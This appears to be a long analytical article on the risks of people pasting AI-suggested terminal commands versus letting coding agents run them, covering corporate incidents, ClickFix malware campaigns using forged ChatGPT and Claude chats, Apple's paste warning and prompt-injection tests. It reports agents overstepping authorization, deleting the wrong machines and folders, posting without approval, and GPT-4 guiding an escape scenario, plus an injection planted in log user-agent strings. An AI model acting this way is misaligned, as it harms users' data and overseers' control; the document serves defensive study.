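Two incidents in March 2026 show what can happen when a person with broad access follows bad advice from an AI. The first was at Amazon, whose retail website had four serious failures in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document about the failures. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back several months, and the later one didn't. The newspaper's article, *Amazon holds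 engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, added that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputed much of this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirements. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

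The two accounts disagree about how often AI contributed to Amazon's failures, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. But Amazon confirms the most relevant fact here, that a person followed bad advice from an AI tool. Roytburg also cites a note, obtained by CNBC, in which the executive in charge wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems.

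Amazon did not describe the advice or say whether the engineer ran a shell command, edited a settings file, or clicked a button in an internal tool. It also did not identify which failure involved the advice. Amazon attributed the six-hour checkout outage to a faulty software deployment, so there is no good reason to assume that the outdated wiki caused it.

The other incident was at Meta, where an engineer used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw Meta's incident report, says the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) says the colleague then acted on the advice. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they weren't authorized to see.

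Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale, but said no user data was mishandled. Privacy Guides adds that other security problems contributed to the severity. As with Amazon, the published accounts don't show whether the colleague ran shell commands. Changing who can read a database may take one command or a few clicks.

Neither incident is a confirmed case of someone pasting a command, and nothing suggests that either person was sending output back to a model. But both are still relevant to the loop. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, says the agent didn't need privileged access to cause a breach, only "a human to trust its output". The employee already had the access. Keeping a model off the machine prevents it from acting alone, but a person who follows its bad advice can still do as much damage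 as their own privileges allow.

### Agents that did the damage themselves

Far more of the documented accidents involve agents that ran the commands themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the April 2026 study, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses not known to have harmed anyone.

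The researchers linked 105 of the reports to user review, including 80 with automatic approval and 31 with uninformative prompts (six had both). They didn't identify user review as a cause in the other 185. Across all the reports, the model's mistakes contributed to 168, and failures in the software around the model, such as easily bypassed filters, contributed to 218.

Of the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks where the researchers could tell how reversible the damage was, 40% caused losses that the user couldn't fully recover, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. Users noticed the damage at once in 83% of cases, but that figure is probably too high for accidents in general, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

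These figures can't show how likely an agent is to destroy files, because people post about a wiped drive more readily than about a file they quickly restored, and nobody counted the commands that ran safely. The study covers only agents, but a person who pasted the same commands would have suffered much the same losses.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar accident. An employee authorized a model to delete three remote virtual machines. The model couldn't find them under the names it had, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them, and removed working copies of code. It later reported that some unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI found that this model overstepped more often than its predecessor, although serious cases remained rare. Anthropic's internal log of such behavior includes a case where an agent misread an instruction and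 deleted branches of a shared code repository.

Pasting the command by hand could have prevented the virtual machine deletions. An employee who had just asked to delete three particular machines would have had a fair chance of noticing three different names in the command before running it.

Another set of accidents makes a weaker case for pasting. In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files without permission. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained that the model would try to redefine `$HOME`, which normally holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder. It would then delete the real home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). In one case, the user stopped the command only after it had deleted most of the folder (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1671*, 2026).

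According to Sottiaux, this happened most often when Codex had full access to the computer and both the sandbox and the automatic reviewer were off. A pasted command normally runs under the same conditions. The person pasting it is the only check, and a line that deletes the home folder may look like routine cleanup of temporary files.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's study of flagged Claude Code sessions comes closest to directly comparing the harm that gets past people with the harm that gets past an automatic check. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of harm at every other severity level tested.

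Sessions were not randomly assigned to manual or auto mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Engineers who, like Chad Kunsman, switch to manual approval for their riskiest work would raise the manual figure. The bias could also run the other way if companies turned on auto mode for long, ambitious jobs with more opportunities for harm.

A separate problem is that both percentages are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, not of all sessions. They could therefore differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose people ran equal numbers of sessions in each mode, and ten in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic did not publish the number of flagged sessions or the share of each mode's sessions that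 its systems flag.

Some harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run without a person's approval. Many users had rules that let shell commands run without asking, and auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules. Part of the gap between manual and auto mode may therefore come from commands that nobody saw. People who run a chatbot's commands by hand have no such rules, so the comparison is weak evidence about them.

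### Whose error it was

Companies tend to record these events as human error, as Amazon did for its retail incident. According to Information Age, Meta said its own incident wouldn't have happened "had the engineer… known better, or did other checks". A Meta spokesperson also emphasized that the agent had made no technical changes itself, which Futurism read as shifting the blame to people.

Amazon had already used the same description when an AI tool reportedly acted directly. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report about Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro change a live system. To fix a problem, it deleted and rebuilt the system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Kiro reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review its changes.

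Amazon called this "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". It said the failure affected one service in one region and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the mistake but pointed out that an AI agent had made it.

Amazon has a point about access. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage whoever issued the command, and the company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The employee at Meta could also have checked the advice before acting on it. But "user error" is an incomplete explanation when the user was following a model's instructions. A company that stops there may retrain the engineer and leave the outdated wiki in place for the tool to use again. (Amazon says it fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.)

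The label also makes bad advice hard to count, especially in the copy-and-paste loop. When an agent deletes files, the user knows which product did it and can complain to its maker. Most of the 290 reports came from GitHub, where many of these products take bug reports. But when someone pastes in a bad command and runs it, the history file records it as the user's own.

There appears to be no similar collection of accidents with pasted commands. That may be because pasting is safer, or because people blame themselves and don't report the accidents. The Meta case, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026), is public only because internal documents reached a journalist. A shop that loses its backups is unlikely to get that kind of attention.

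People who paste commands can easily keep a better record with `script`, a program available on macOS and most Linux systems that saves everything the terminal displays to a file. Comparing that file with a saved copy of the chat shows whether the person ran what the model suggested. The file may also contain passwords or customers' names, so it needs the same care as the data itself.

### Confining a pasted command

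A person can limit pasted commands in some of the ways a sandbox limits an agent. The simplest is to run them from a separate account without `sudo`. To investigate the full disk, the shop could create an account that can read the logs and measure most folders but can't change anything in `/srv/backups`. The command with the stray space would then fail with "Permission denied" instead of emptying the folder.

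A limited account can't finish the repair, because the repair eventually requires deleting something. But the person can paste the diagnostic commands into the limited account and use the administrator's account only for the deletion, so only one command in four needs a careful reading. The danger is that a chatbot will often respond to "Permission denied" by suggesting the same command with `sudo` in front. The person should take that as a reason to stop and reread the command.

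On a laptop, the files that matter usually belong to the user's own account, so removing `sudo` doesn't protect them. Running the commands from a second account that can't access the user's documents protects those documents, but this only works if the task doesn't involve them.

The shop could also run the command first on a machine that nobody minds losing. It could rent a second server for an hour, restore a backup of the site onto it, and paste the commands there. Restoring the backup also tests whether it works. The copy needs some isolation, because it may hold the same passwords as the original, and a script on it could email real customers or change the live database.

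Many hosting companies can also take a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole server, before a risky command. Restoring the snapshot brings back deleted files but discards everything recorded since, including new orders. A snapshot is therefore most useful if the person checks the command's result within minutes.

YoloFS, an experimental file system built by the team that ran the 290-report study, avoids some of this loss. Like the preview program `try`, it holds back a command's changes until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still have rejected the changes in the other three. The team tested YoloFS with agents, but it runs commands from the terminal, so it could presumably hold back a pasted command's changes too.

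Backups matter most when the other limits fail, but they help only if the bad command can't reach them. The shop keeps its backups on the same disk as its website, so one command run as root, or a disk failure, can erase both. A startup called PocketOS lost its backups when an agent deleted its production database. Index.vn reports that the hosting company, Railway, stored them in the same place as the original data. PocketOS was left with a copy that was three months old.

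A backup is safer on another machine or service, protected by a password or key that isn't stored on the server. An external disk offers the same protection only while it is unplugged, since `rm` can delete files on a connected disk like any others. It also helps to keep some older copies, because if a deletion goes unnoticed for a month, every recent backup may lack the deleted files.

Git, which records successive versions of a project, is a poor substitute for a backup, though programmers often rely on it as one. It covers only the files they choose to track, which usually leaves out large files and those that hold passwords. It also keeps its history in a folder inside the project, where a bad command can delete it along with the project.

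These copies don't help if a command sends a private key to a stranger. The owner has to cancel the key, preferably before anyone uses it, and issue a new one. A limited account that can't read the key would prevent the leak. About 17% of the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks in the 290-report study involved leaked secrets.

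## How attackers use the habit of pasting commands

Most of the bad commands described so far were mistakes. Criminals also write harmful commands on purpose and persuade people to run them, in a fraud called ClickFix. The fraud works even if the victim's software has no flaw, because the victim opens the terminal, pastes the command and presses Enter.

The name "ClickFix" comes from fake "Fix It" prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*. Someone trying to read a page or join a video call sees an error message with steps for fixing the problem. Other versions imitate a CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell people from programs. Help Net Security's *ClickFix is changing the economics of social engineering* (2026) explains that the page copies the command to the visitor's clipboard before showing any instructions. The visitor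 only has to paste the command, and may not see it until after pasting it.

The command usually installs an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can buy a complete kit for $250 a month, or $1,800 for a lifetime license, so they don't need to know how to write malware.

An ordinary ClickFix page depends on the same willingness to run a command because the instructions sound helpful, but it involves no chatbot and the victim doesn't paste any output back.

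### How common ClickFix is

Security companies agree that ClickFix is one of the main ways attackers get into computers, but their figures vary widely. *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that it accounted for 47% of the cases in 2025 where Microsoft's Defender Experts identified how an attacker first got in. *What's Trending* (Bartkus, 2026), a report by the security company ReliaQuest, ranks ClickFix as the most common way in from March to May 2026, but the category that contains it made up only 14.9% of the total.

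The two companies have different customers and classify attacks differently, so these figures don't show a decline. Netskope's *ClickFix* page ranks ClickFix first among the threats the company tracks, despite a 31% fall from the previous period.

All these figures describe attacks that security companies detected. None shows what share of the people who reach a ClickFix page paste the command, and a comparison with the experiments on permission prompts would need that share.

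Howard Oakley, who has criticized chatbots for sending Mac users to Terminal, also thinks they have made people easier to fool. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026), he argues that search engines, and more recently AI assistants, have made it seem normal to paste "magic spells", the habit ClickFix relies on.

Oakley's explanation is plausible but untested. Chatbots can't be the whole cause, since many victims paste a command to get past a fake CAPTCHA, which doesn't resemble advice from an AI.

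### A forged ChatGPT conversation

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes a case from December 5, 2025 that began with much the same problem as the shop's. A Mac user searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". Two conversations appeared near the top of the results, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, read it, and ran the command it recommended. The command installed AMOS, an infostealer that took the user's password and used it to gain full control of the Mac.

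ChatGPT lets people publish a conversation at a public link. An attacker created one such conversation and pushed it up the search results. The page really was on chatgpt.com, so checking the address wouldn't have helped.

Huntress, a security company, counts five layers of trust that the attack used. People trust search engines to rank good results first, and they trust ChatGPT's website. The page looked like any other ChatGPT conversation, and its advice sounded reasonable, with assurances that the command "does not touch your personal data". Finally, many people are used to copying Terminal commands from forums and chatbots, so victims didn't have to be especially careless to run this one.

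Users would have learned little from reading the command, because the attacker had encoded the download address. The attacker had also written the description, which was the readable part of the page. The request for a password might not have seemed odd, since genuine maintenance commands often need one.

The case shows that a person can read the instructions and still run a malicious command. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the people who opened the same page and left. Huntress also doesn't explain how it knows that the user read the conversation, or say how closely the user read it.

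The victim was reading somebody else's conversation, which the attacker had staged, rather than getting bad advice from their own chatbot. Nagar, Waugh and Ragazzi, of the security firm Kroll, investigated a similar case, in which a ChatGPT conversation supposedly explained how to fix a Mac's sound. They tried to recreate the conversation from what appeared to be its original prompt, but ChatGPT gave them a safety message instead. They concluded that the attacker had found a way around the model's safeguards.

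Someone who starts their own chat and describes their own problem avoids this particular trap. The victim in the Huntress case could also have pasted the command into a new chat and asked what it did. The model might well have decoded the address and warned against running the command.

### Shared chats in 2026

Attackers soon used Claude in the same way. In February 2026 they published malicious instructions as Claude artifacts, which are documents or small programs that users make with Claude and can share publicly. Rescana's *Claude LLM Artifacts Exploited to Distribute Mac Infostealer Malware* says a single artifact received more than 15,000 views. Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026) cites more than 15,600 people across two versions of the attack. Both figures count people who saw the instructions, most of whom may not have followed them.

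A later campaign targeted people with more technical knowledge. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* covers it from April 8 to June 14, 2026. The attackers bought Google ads aimed mostly at people looking for AI development tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The ads first led to fake download pages. On May 6 they began leading to shared chats on claude.ai, and by late May all the activity Trend Micro observed was there.

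Trend Micro recorded about 2,500 visits, roughly 630 of them to the shared chats. It calls the visitors victims, but it counted visits, not infections. After Trend Micro reported the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the conversations, and began adding protections to its sharing feature.

The attackers also made the chats look official. Zscaler's *ClaudeFix* found conversations labeled "Shared by Apple Support" in a campaign that ran from June 12 to 19. The attackers had probably just entered "Apple Support" as their display name. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* describes a victim who searched for how to install Claude on a Mac and reached a chat with the same label.

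These campaigns moved the trick from repairs to installing software, where it is harder to spot because many genuine developer tools also install with a single pasted line. Trend Micro advises people to distrust any installation that requires pasting a command from a web page, especially a command containing unreadable text. Developers who rejected every such installation would have to avoid a lot of legitimate software. Going directly to the maker's website instead of clicking an ad is easier, and would have avoided these forged chats.

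### Apple's paste warning

Apple responded in macOS 26.4, released on March 24, 2026. Some people who paste a command into Terminal now see an alert headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked". The alert says scammers often encourage people to paste text into Terminal, and offers a "Paste Anyway" button.

The Mac doesn't check the command before showing the alert, although the heading suggests that it has found something wrong. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* explains that the alert appears for any pasted text if three conditions hold: the user hasn't opened Terminal in the past 30 days, the Mac has no common developer tools installed, and the text comes from one of certain apps, including popular browsers and messaging programs. Apple also leaves the alert off for the first 24 hours after someone sets up a Mac.

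Two other alerts concern known malware. In any terminal app, including for developers, macOS checks the internet addresses that a pasted command contacts and watches how the resulting programs behave. If it recognizes malware, it blocks the command and displays "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked". A similar alert covers malicious scripts. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* notes that neither alert has a "Paste Anyway" button, although according to Apple's guide, users can override the block on some saved scripts through Finder, the Mac's file manager.

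The paste warning lists "chat agents" among the common sources of harmful instructions, alongside websites and phone calls. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* says only that scammers use these channels. Apple probably had AI chatbots in mind, because the forged ChatGPT conversations had appeared less than four months earlier, but the phrase could also refer to scammers posing as support workers in a chat window. The warning depends on the app the command was copied from, not on who wrote it, so a genuine ChatGPT answer copied from Safari triggers it under the same conditions as a forged one.

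The warning comes too early for someone using the copy-and-paste loop. A person who hasn't opened Terminal for months sees it when pasting the chatbot's first command, which is likely to be harmless, such as `df -h`. *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, an early analysis by acodega, says that clicking "Paste Anyway" turns the warning off permanently. If so, the person will get no warning when they later paste a command from the chatbot that deletes a folder.

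### Whether the warning works

The first people to test the warning had trouble making it appear. *Saving us from ourselves?* describes copying two risky commands from a test page in Safari into Terminal. One deleted a test folder, and the other downloaded a script that did the same. Both ran without a warning. AppleInsider couldn't reproduce the warning either and wondered whether it was a hoax.

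Both may well have failed because they were testing on Macs where the warning was suppressed. People who write about Macs tend to use Terminal often or have developer tools installed, and either prevents the warning. acodega found that pasting "hello world" triggers it on a Mac that meets the conditions. Wardle (2026) examined Apple's code in *No Paste for You!* and found that macOS records which app the text came from and which app receives it, much as the early analyses had described.

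The exemption makes sense, because developers would soon learn to dismiss a warning that appeared every day. But it also means many of the people the 2026 campaigns targeted don't see the warning. Someone who searches for Claude Code is likely to have a code editor already, and would have to rely on macOS recognizing the malware.

Attackers also had a way around the paste warning within about two weeks. On April 8, *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) described a fake Apple page about reclaiming disk space. Its "Execute" button opened Script Editor, another app that comes with every Mac, with the malicious script already filled in. The paste warning didn't apply because the victim didn't have to paste anything, though the newest version of macOS showed a different warning. Xhaflaire still considers Apple's change a "meaningful friction point".

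Many attackers kept telling people to use Terminal, including those behind the claude.ai campaigns in May and June. In *Atomic MacOS (AMOS) stealer infection*, Duncan (2026) describes deliberately infecting a lab Mac on July 31 by following a web page's instructions to paste a command into Terminal. The continued use of this method suggests that it still works on enough people to be worthwhile, whether because they have older versions of macOS, are exempt from the warning, or click past it.

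There appears to be no public evidence of how many infections the warning has prevented. Apple hasn't published how many people see it or choose "Paste Anyway". A rare warning should get more attention than a permission prompt that appears dozens of times a day, so Anthropic's experiment with testers may not predict how people respond to this one. But a victim who sees this warning is following instructions they already trust, and a forged chat can easily include instructions to expect an alert and click through it.

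### The equivalent attack on agents

An attacker who wants a coding agent to run a harmful command has to manipulate a model instead of a person, usually by planting a prompt injection in something the agent will read.

Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each one ten times against each model. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

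| Model and permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | None of 720 against any model |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The results reflect the Claude models' own resistance to attacks more than the effect of auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, only about one attack in 1,100 worked, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's reviewer made a more visible difference, cutting the success rate by more than two-thirds to 5.83%, but 42 of 720 attacks still got through.

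Anthropic published these results in the same announcement as its experiment with testers, and has the same commercial interest in them. Some details count against bias. For example, Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which should, if anything, have made them more effective against Claude than against GPT. But Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the protections built into the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results.

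A test with no successful attacks doesn't rule out risk, either. Repeating one scenario ten times provides much less information than testing ten different ones. If 4% of all such scenarios worked reliably, a random sample of 72 would still include none of them about one time in 20. A real attacker can also keep changing an attack until it works against the current version.

The large share of infections that begin with ClickFix doesn't show that people are easier to fool than agents. The ClickFix figures are shares of successful attacks, while the low rates Trajectory Labs measured are shares of attempts that succeeded. ClickFix could lead to many infections even if only one visitor in 1,000 pasted the command, as long as enough people saw the page. No published test appears to have given people and agents the same malicious instructions.

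The two attacks also spread differently. Every copy of a model has much the same weaknesses, so an attacker can practice privately on one copy and then use whatever works against thousands of users. But the model's maker can fix the weakness for everyone at once. People vary more, and security companies can do little for them except offer training. ReliaQuest recommends teaching staff never to paste commands into Terminal, which would rule out the copy-and-paste loop.

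If Claude Code had tried to run the command from the Huntress case, its sandbox would have held up the download if switched on, and auto mode would normally have blocked the command. Claude Code also wouldn't normally have had the Mac's password. The user ran the command in Terminal, where nothing stopped the download, and typed in the password when prompted.

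## What goes back to the model, and who keeps the loop going

The victim in the Huntress case typed a password into a malicious program. Someone who pastes command output into a chatbot can reveal a password without running anything harmful, because an ordinary command may print one.

### Secrets in pasted output

Suppose the shop's website can't connect to its database. A chatbot might reasonably suggest `env`, which lists the settings that the shell passes to programs, often including passwords and keys. If the person pastes the whole list into the chat, the database password ends up in a chat history on another company's servers. Logs can also reveal customers' names and email addresses.

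Companies that sell data-protection software have measured what employees put into chatbots, but none of their published figures separates out terminal output. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report*, which covers 222 companies, found that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools in 2025 involved sensitive data. Cyberhaven estimates that the average employee enters sensitive data into these tools once every three days. LayerX, another security company, found a much higher rate. According to eSecurity Planet's *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds*, LayerX reports that people who paste into AI tools do so 6.8 times a day, and 3.8 of those pastes include sensitive corporate data.

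LayerX's rate is about 11 times Cyberhaven's, partly because it leaves out employees who never paste. The meaning of "sensitive" also varies, since Cyberhaven's report relies on each customer's own rules, which could cover a sales forecast. The 77% in eSecurity Planet's headline is misleading too. Briefly's *Employees regularly paste company secrets into ChatGPT* reports that 45% of employees used AI tools and that 77% of those users pasted data of any kind into them.

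In a narrower study, *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) searched for actual keys in 82,843 ChatGPT conversations containing code, all from April 2023 to May 2024. They found real keys supplied by the user in 84 conversations, or about one in 1,000. Several users had pasted the same key more than once, so there were only 34 different keys, some of which still worked.

That is probably an undercount, because the search matched recognizable patterns, such as text beginning with "SECRET", and would miss an unlabeled password. It also didn't count customer data. Still, the count suggests people paste working keys into coding chats far less often than the vendors' figures for "sensitive data" might imply.

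When an employee pastes a key, the employer may have no way to find or delete it. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses LayerX's data, says 47% of AI conversations at work go through personal accounts.

Agents can leak secrets in much the same way. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that when an agent's command prints a password, the password goes straight to the model. In the copy-and-paste loop, the person can at least replace it with "PASSWORD" before pasting, but to catch it they have to read the output carefully, and the output may be much longer than the command.

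### Hostile text in pasted output

Pasted output can also carry a prompt injection. A web server's log usually records how each visitor's browser identifies itself, and a visitor can change that to any text. An attacker could use it to instruct any model that reads the log to recommend a particular download. When the website fails, the person pastes the last fifty lines of the log into the chat, including the attacker's instruction.

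The attack depends on somebody pasting that part of the log and then running the command the model suggests, and the person might notice a sentence of English among the errors. But logs are tedious to read, and the command would come from a chatbot the person already trusts.

Pasting makes the attack easier in one respect. An agent's software labels command output as output, so developers can train the model to distrust instructions inside it. In a chat, the output arrives as part of the user's own message. The user can reduce the confusion by marking where the log begins and ends, but the model may still follow instructions inside it.

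An agent may also have a classifier that blocks actions that appear to result from hostile content the model has read, as Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode does.

No one appears to have published a test of attacks through pasted terminal output. Trajectory Labs found low attack success rates against Claude, which is encouraging, but it tested agents, so the results don't show how well a chatbot resists text that seems to come from its user.

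### What the person leaves out

People reporting a fault often leave out information needed to diagnose it. *FeedAIde* (2026) cites research finding that about 45% of developers' replies to App Store reviews asked for more details. Many users never answered. A chatbot can ask for missing information immediately, but it may have no sign that anything is missing.

In the disk example, suppose the person pastes only the last five lines of the folder listing because they show the largest sizes. Those lines cover the disk as a whole and the backup folders. An omitted line, a few lines higher, shows 6 gigabytes in `/var/log`, where the system and many programs keep their logs.

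In the five lines, last year's backups look like the obvious thing to delete. The full listing might have led the model to investigate why a small shop had 6 gigabytes of logs and find that a faulty program was filling the disk. If the log grows by a gigabyte a day, deleting the backups keeps the site running for only 19 days.

The person in this example left out lines that seemed unimportant. People may also drop warnings such as "Permission denied", which would show that the listing is incomplete. The model's own command can hide evidence too, because `tail -n 15` prints only the last fifteen lines.

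This conflicts with the advice to remove secrets. Deleting every line that contains a customer's name could remove the line that explains the fault. It is usually better to replace each name with a label, such as "customer-1", and use the same label throughout.

Incomplete requests also cause trouble in ordinary chats. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 249,834 Claude.ai chats from April and May 2026. About half contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. Incomplete requests contributed to about 61% of those cases, mostly in combination with the model misreading what the user wanted. Users often fixed the problem by pasting in the missing text.

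### Who chooses the next command

The person starts every turn of the loop, but the model's previous reply often includes instructions to run a command and paste back the output. The person can stop by ignoring those instructions, but to choose a different next step, they need another idea about what might be wrong. In the disk example, the model chose all four commands, though the person could have refused any of them.

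Shao and colleagues classed 72% of chats as led by the human with the AI assisting, which suggests at first sight that people are in charge. The AI worked largely on its own in 18.2% of chats overall, but in only 4.2% of those about faulty consumer hardware.

But someone who describes a fault, runs each suggested command and reports the result is active at every turn, so a model might well label the chat as human-led even if the chatbot chose every step. For each question, the researchers also compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations and revised the instructions until all the labels for those ten matched, so the check doesn't show how often the model mislabels new conversations.

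Users seldom reject a chatbot's help outright. Shao and colleagues found that this was the main response in only 1–2% of chats. Users restarted the conversation in 0.8% of chats with friction, though the researchers couldn't see when someone left and opened a new chat. Challenging the model's reasoning seemed to help. When users responded to friction this way, the friction led to something useful, such as a clarification, in 81.5% of chats, but these users may already have known more about the subject.

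People using agents object much more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of their requests, though pushback included reports that something had failed. Someone who pastes an error message into a chat is also reporting a failure, and usually leaves the model to decide what to try next.

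The model's questions may make people less watchful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment with 180 participants, people noticed 40% of a model's errors when it had asked them clarifying questions and 50% when it hadn't. They reported 30% of the errors with questions and 38% without. A request to run `df -h` is different from a clarifying question, but both can make the model seem to be investigating carefully.

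Beginners seem to give up when a chat goes wrong rather than correct the chatbot. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a small interview study, found that inexperienced users commonly abandoned such chats because they hadn't realized they could tell the chatbot what to fix. Among Claude Code users, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

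Giving up can be the right decision. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), people reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages and 12% of those without. Failed conversations averaged about six user messages, twice as many as successful ones. Hard problems take longer, so the extra messages may not have caused the failures. But someone whose sixth command has just failed has good reason to ask the chatbot what else could explain the fault, or to find a person who knows the system.

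### Michal Kosinski's exchange with GPT-4

A person can easily end up following the model's lead. In March 2023, Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford, wrote on Twitter that when he asked GPT-4 whether it needed help escaping, it asked for its own documentation and wrote Python code for him to run on his computer.

The first version didn't work as intended, and GPT-4 corrected it. Kosinski wrote in the thread, which Fox News quotes, that he "did not have to write anything, just followed its instructions", though he also said he made some suggestions. The plan took about 30 minutes.

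The code connected Kosinski's computer to GPT-4 through its API, an interface that lets programs send text to a model and receive its replies. It included a message explaining the situation to the new copy of GPT-4. Once connected, the model proposed code to search Google for how a person trapped inside a computer could return to the real world, and Kosinski stopped there.

He presented the exchange as evidence of a "novel threat: AI taking control of people and their computers". Critics called him alarmist. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has an 'escape' plan and wants to become human* noted that his exact prompts were unknown and said its own attempts to get similar behavior had failed.

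Kosinski's later account supports some of the criticism. He told Gilson (*Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, 2023) that he had instructed ChatGPT to play a person trapped inside a machine and pretending to be an AI. The odd Google search therefore continued a story that Kosinski had started. He also said he wasn't claiming that the model had goals or really wanted to escape.

The exchange shows how a person who relays commands and output can gradually build an agent by hand, though it is poor evidence that GPT-4 wanted anything. Kosinski supplied the idea of an escape, and the model then began guiding him. "The roles were reversed really quickly," he told Gilson. He could still stop, and he did, but by then he had run code that gave the model a more direct connection to his computer.

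### One command or ten actions

Defenders of the loop say it keeps the work at a human pace. For comparison, Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It counted how many actions, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command, the agent took after each user message.

| Type of session | Agent's actions per user message |
|---|---|
| All sessions, on average | About 10 |
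| User made over 80% of decisions about how to do the work | About 8 |
| Claude made over 80% of decisions about what to do | About 16 |
| Novice user | About 5 |
| Expert user | About 12 |

A typical session had about four user messages, which suggests roughly 40 actions in all. In about 2% of sessions, the agent averaged more than 100 actions per message. In the copy-and-paste loop, the user normally sends back the output of one command per message.

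The difference is smaller if only shell commands are counted. In Baumann and colleagues' data, a little over 45% of agents' actions were shell commands, so ten actions would include four or five. The ten actions were also not necessarily unsupervised, because the user may have answered permission prompts between messages, which the count doesn't include.

Even so, agents work much faster than people can paste. The median Claude Code turn in Baumann and colleagues' data lasted about 20 seconds, less than the half-minute that one careful paste might take. Even users who made most of the detailed decisions set off about eight actions at a time.

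A slower pace doesn't mean the person makes more of the decisions. Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it, including which commands to run).

Nobody appears to have applied the same test to people who paste commands. They run every command themselves, but the chatbot usually decides which ones to run, so their share of execution decisions could easily be as low as an agent user's. They may make fewer planning decisions than agent users, because a developer using an agent has usually decided what to build, while someone with a broken website may only know that it should work again.

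### Why people stop carrying text

The loop's slow pace is also the main reason to stop using it. Each time a command fails, the person has to copy and paste again. In 2023, Kosinski had to run GPT-4's faulty code and go back for a new version. A coding agent would now do both steps without him.

An agent also avoids some of the omissions. In the disk example, it would read all fifteen lines of the folder listing, including the one showing 6 gigabytes of logs. It might still draw the wrong conclusion, but it wouldn't depend on the person to guess which lines mattered.

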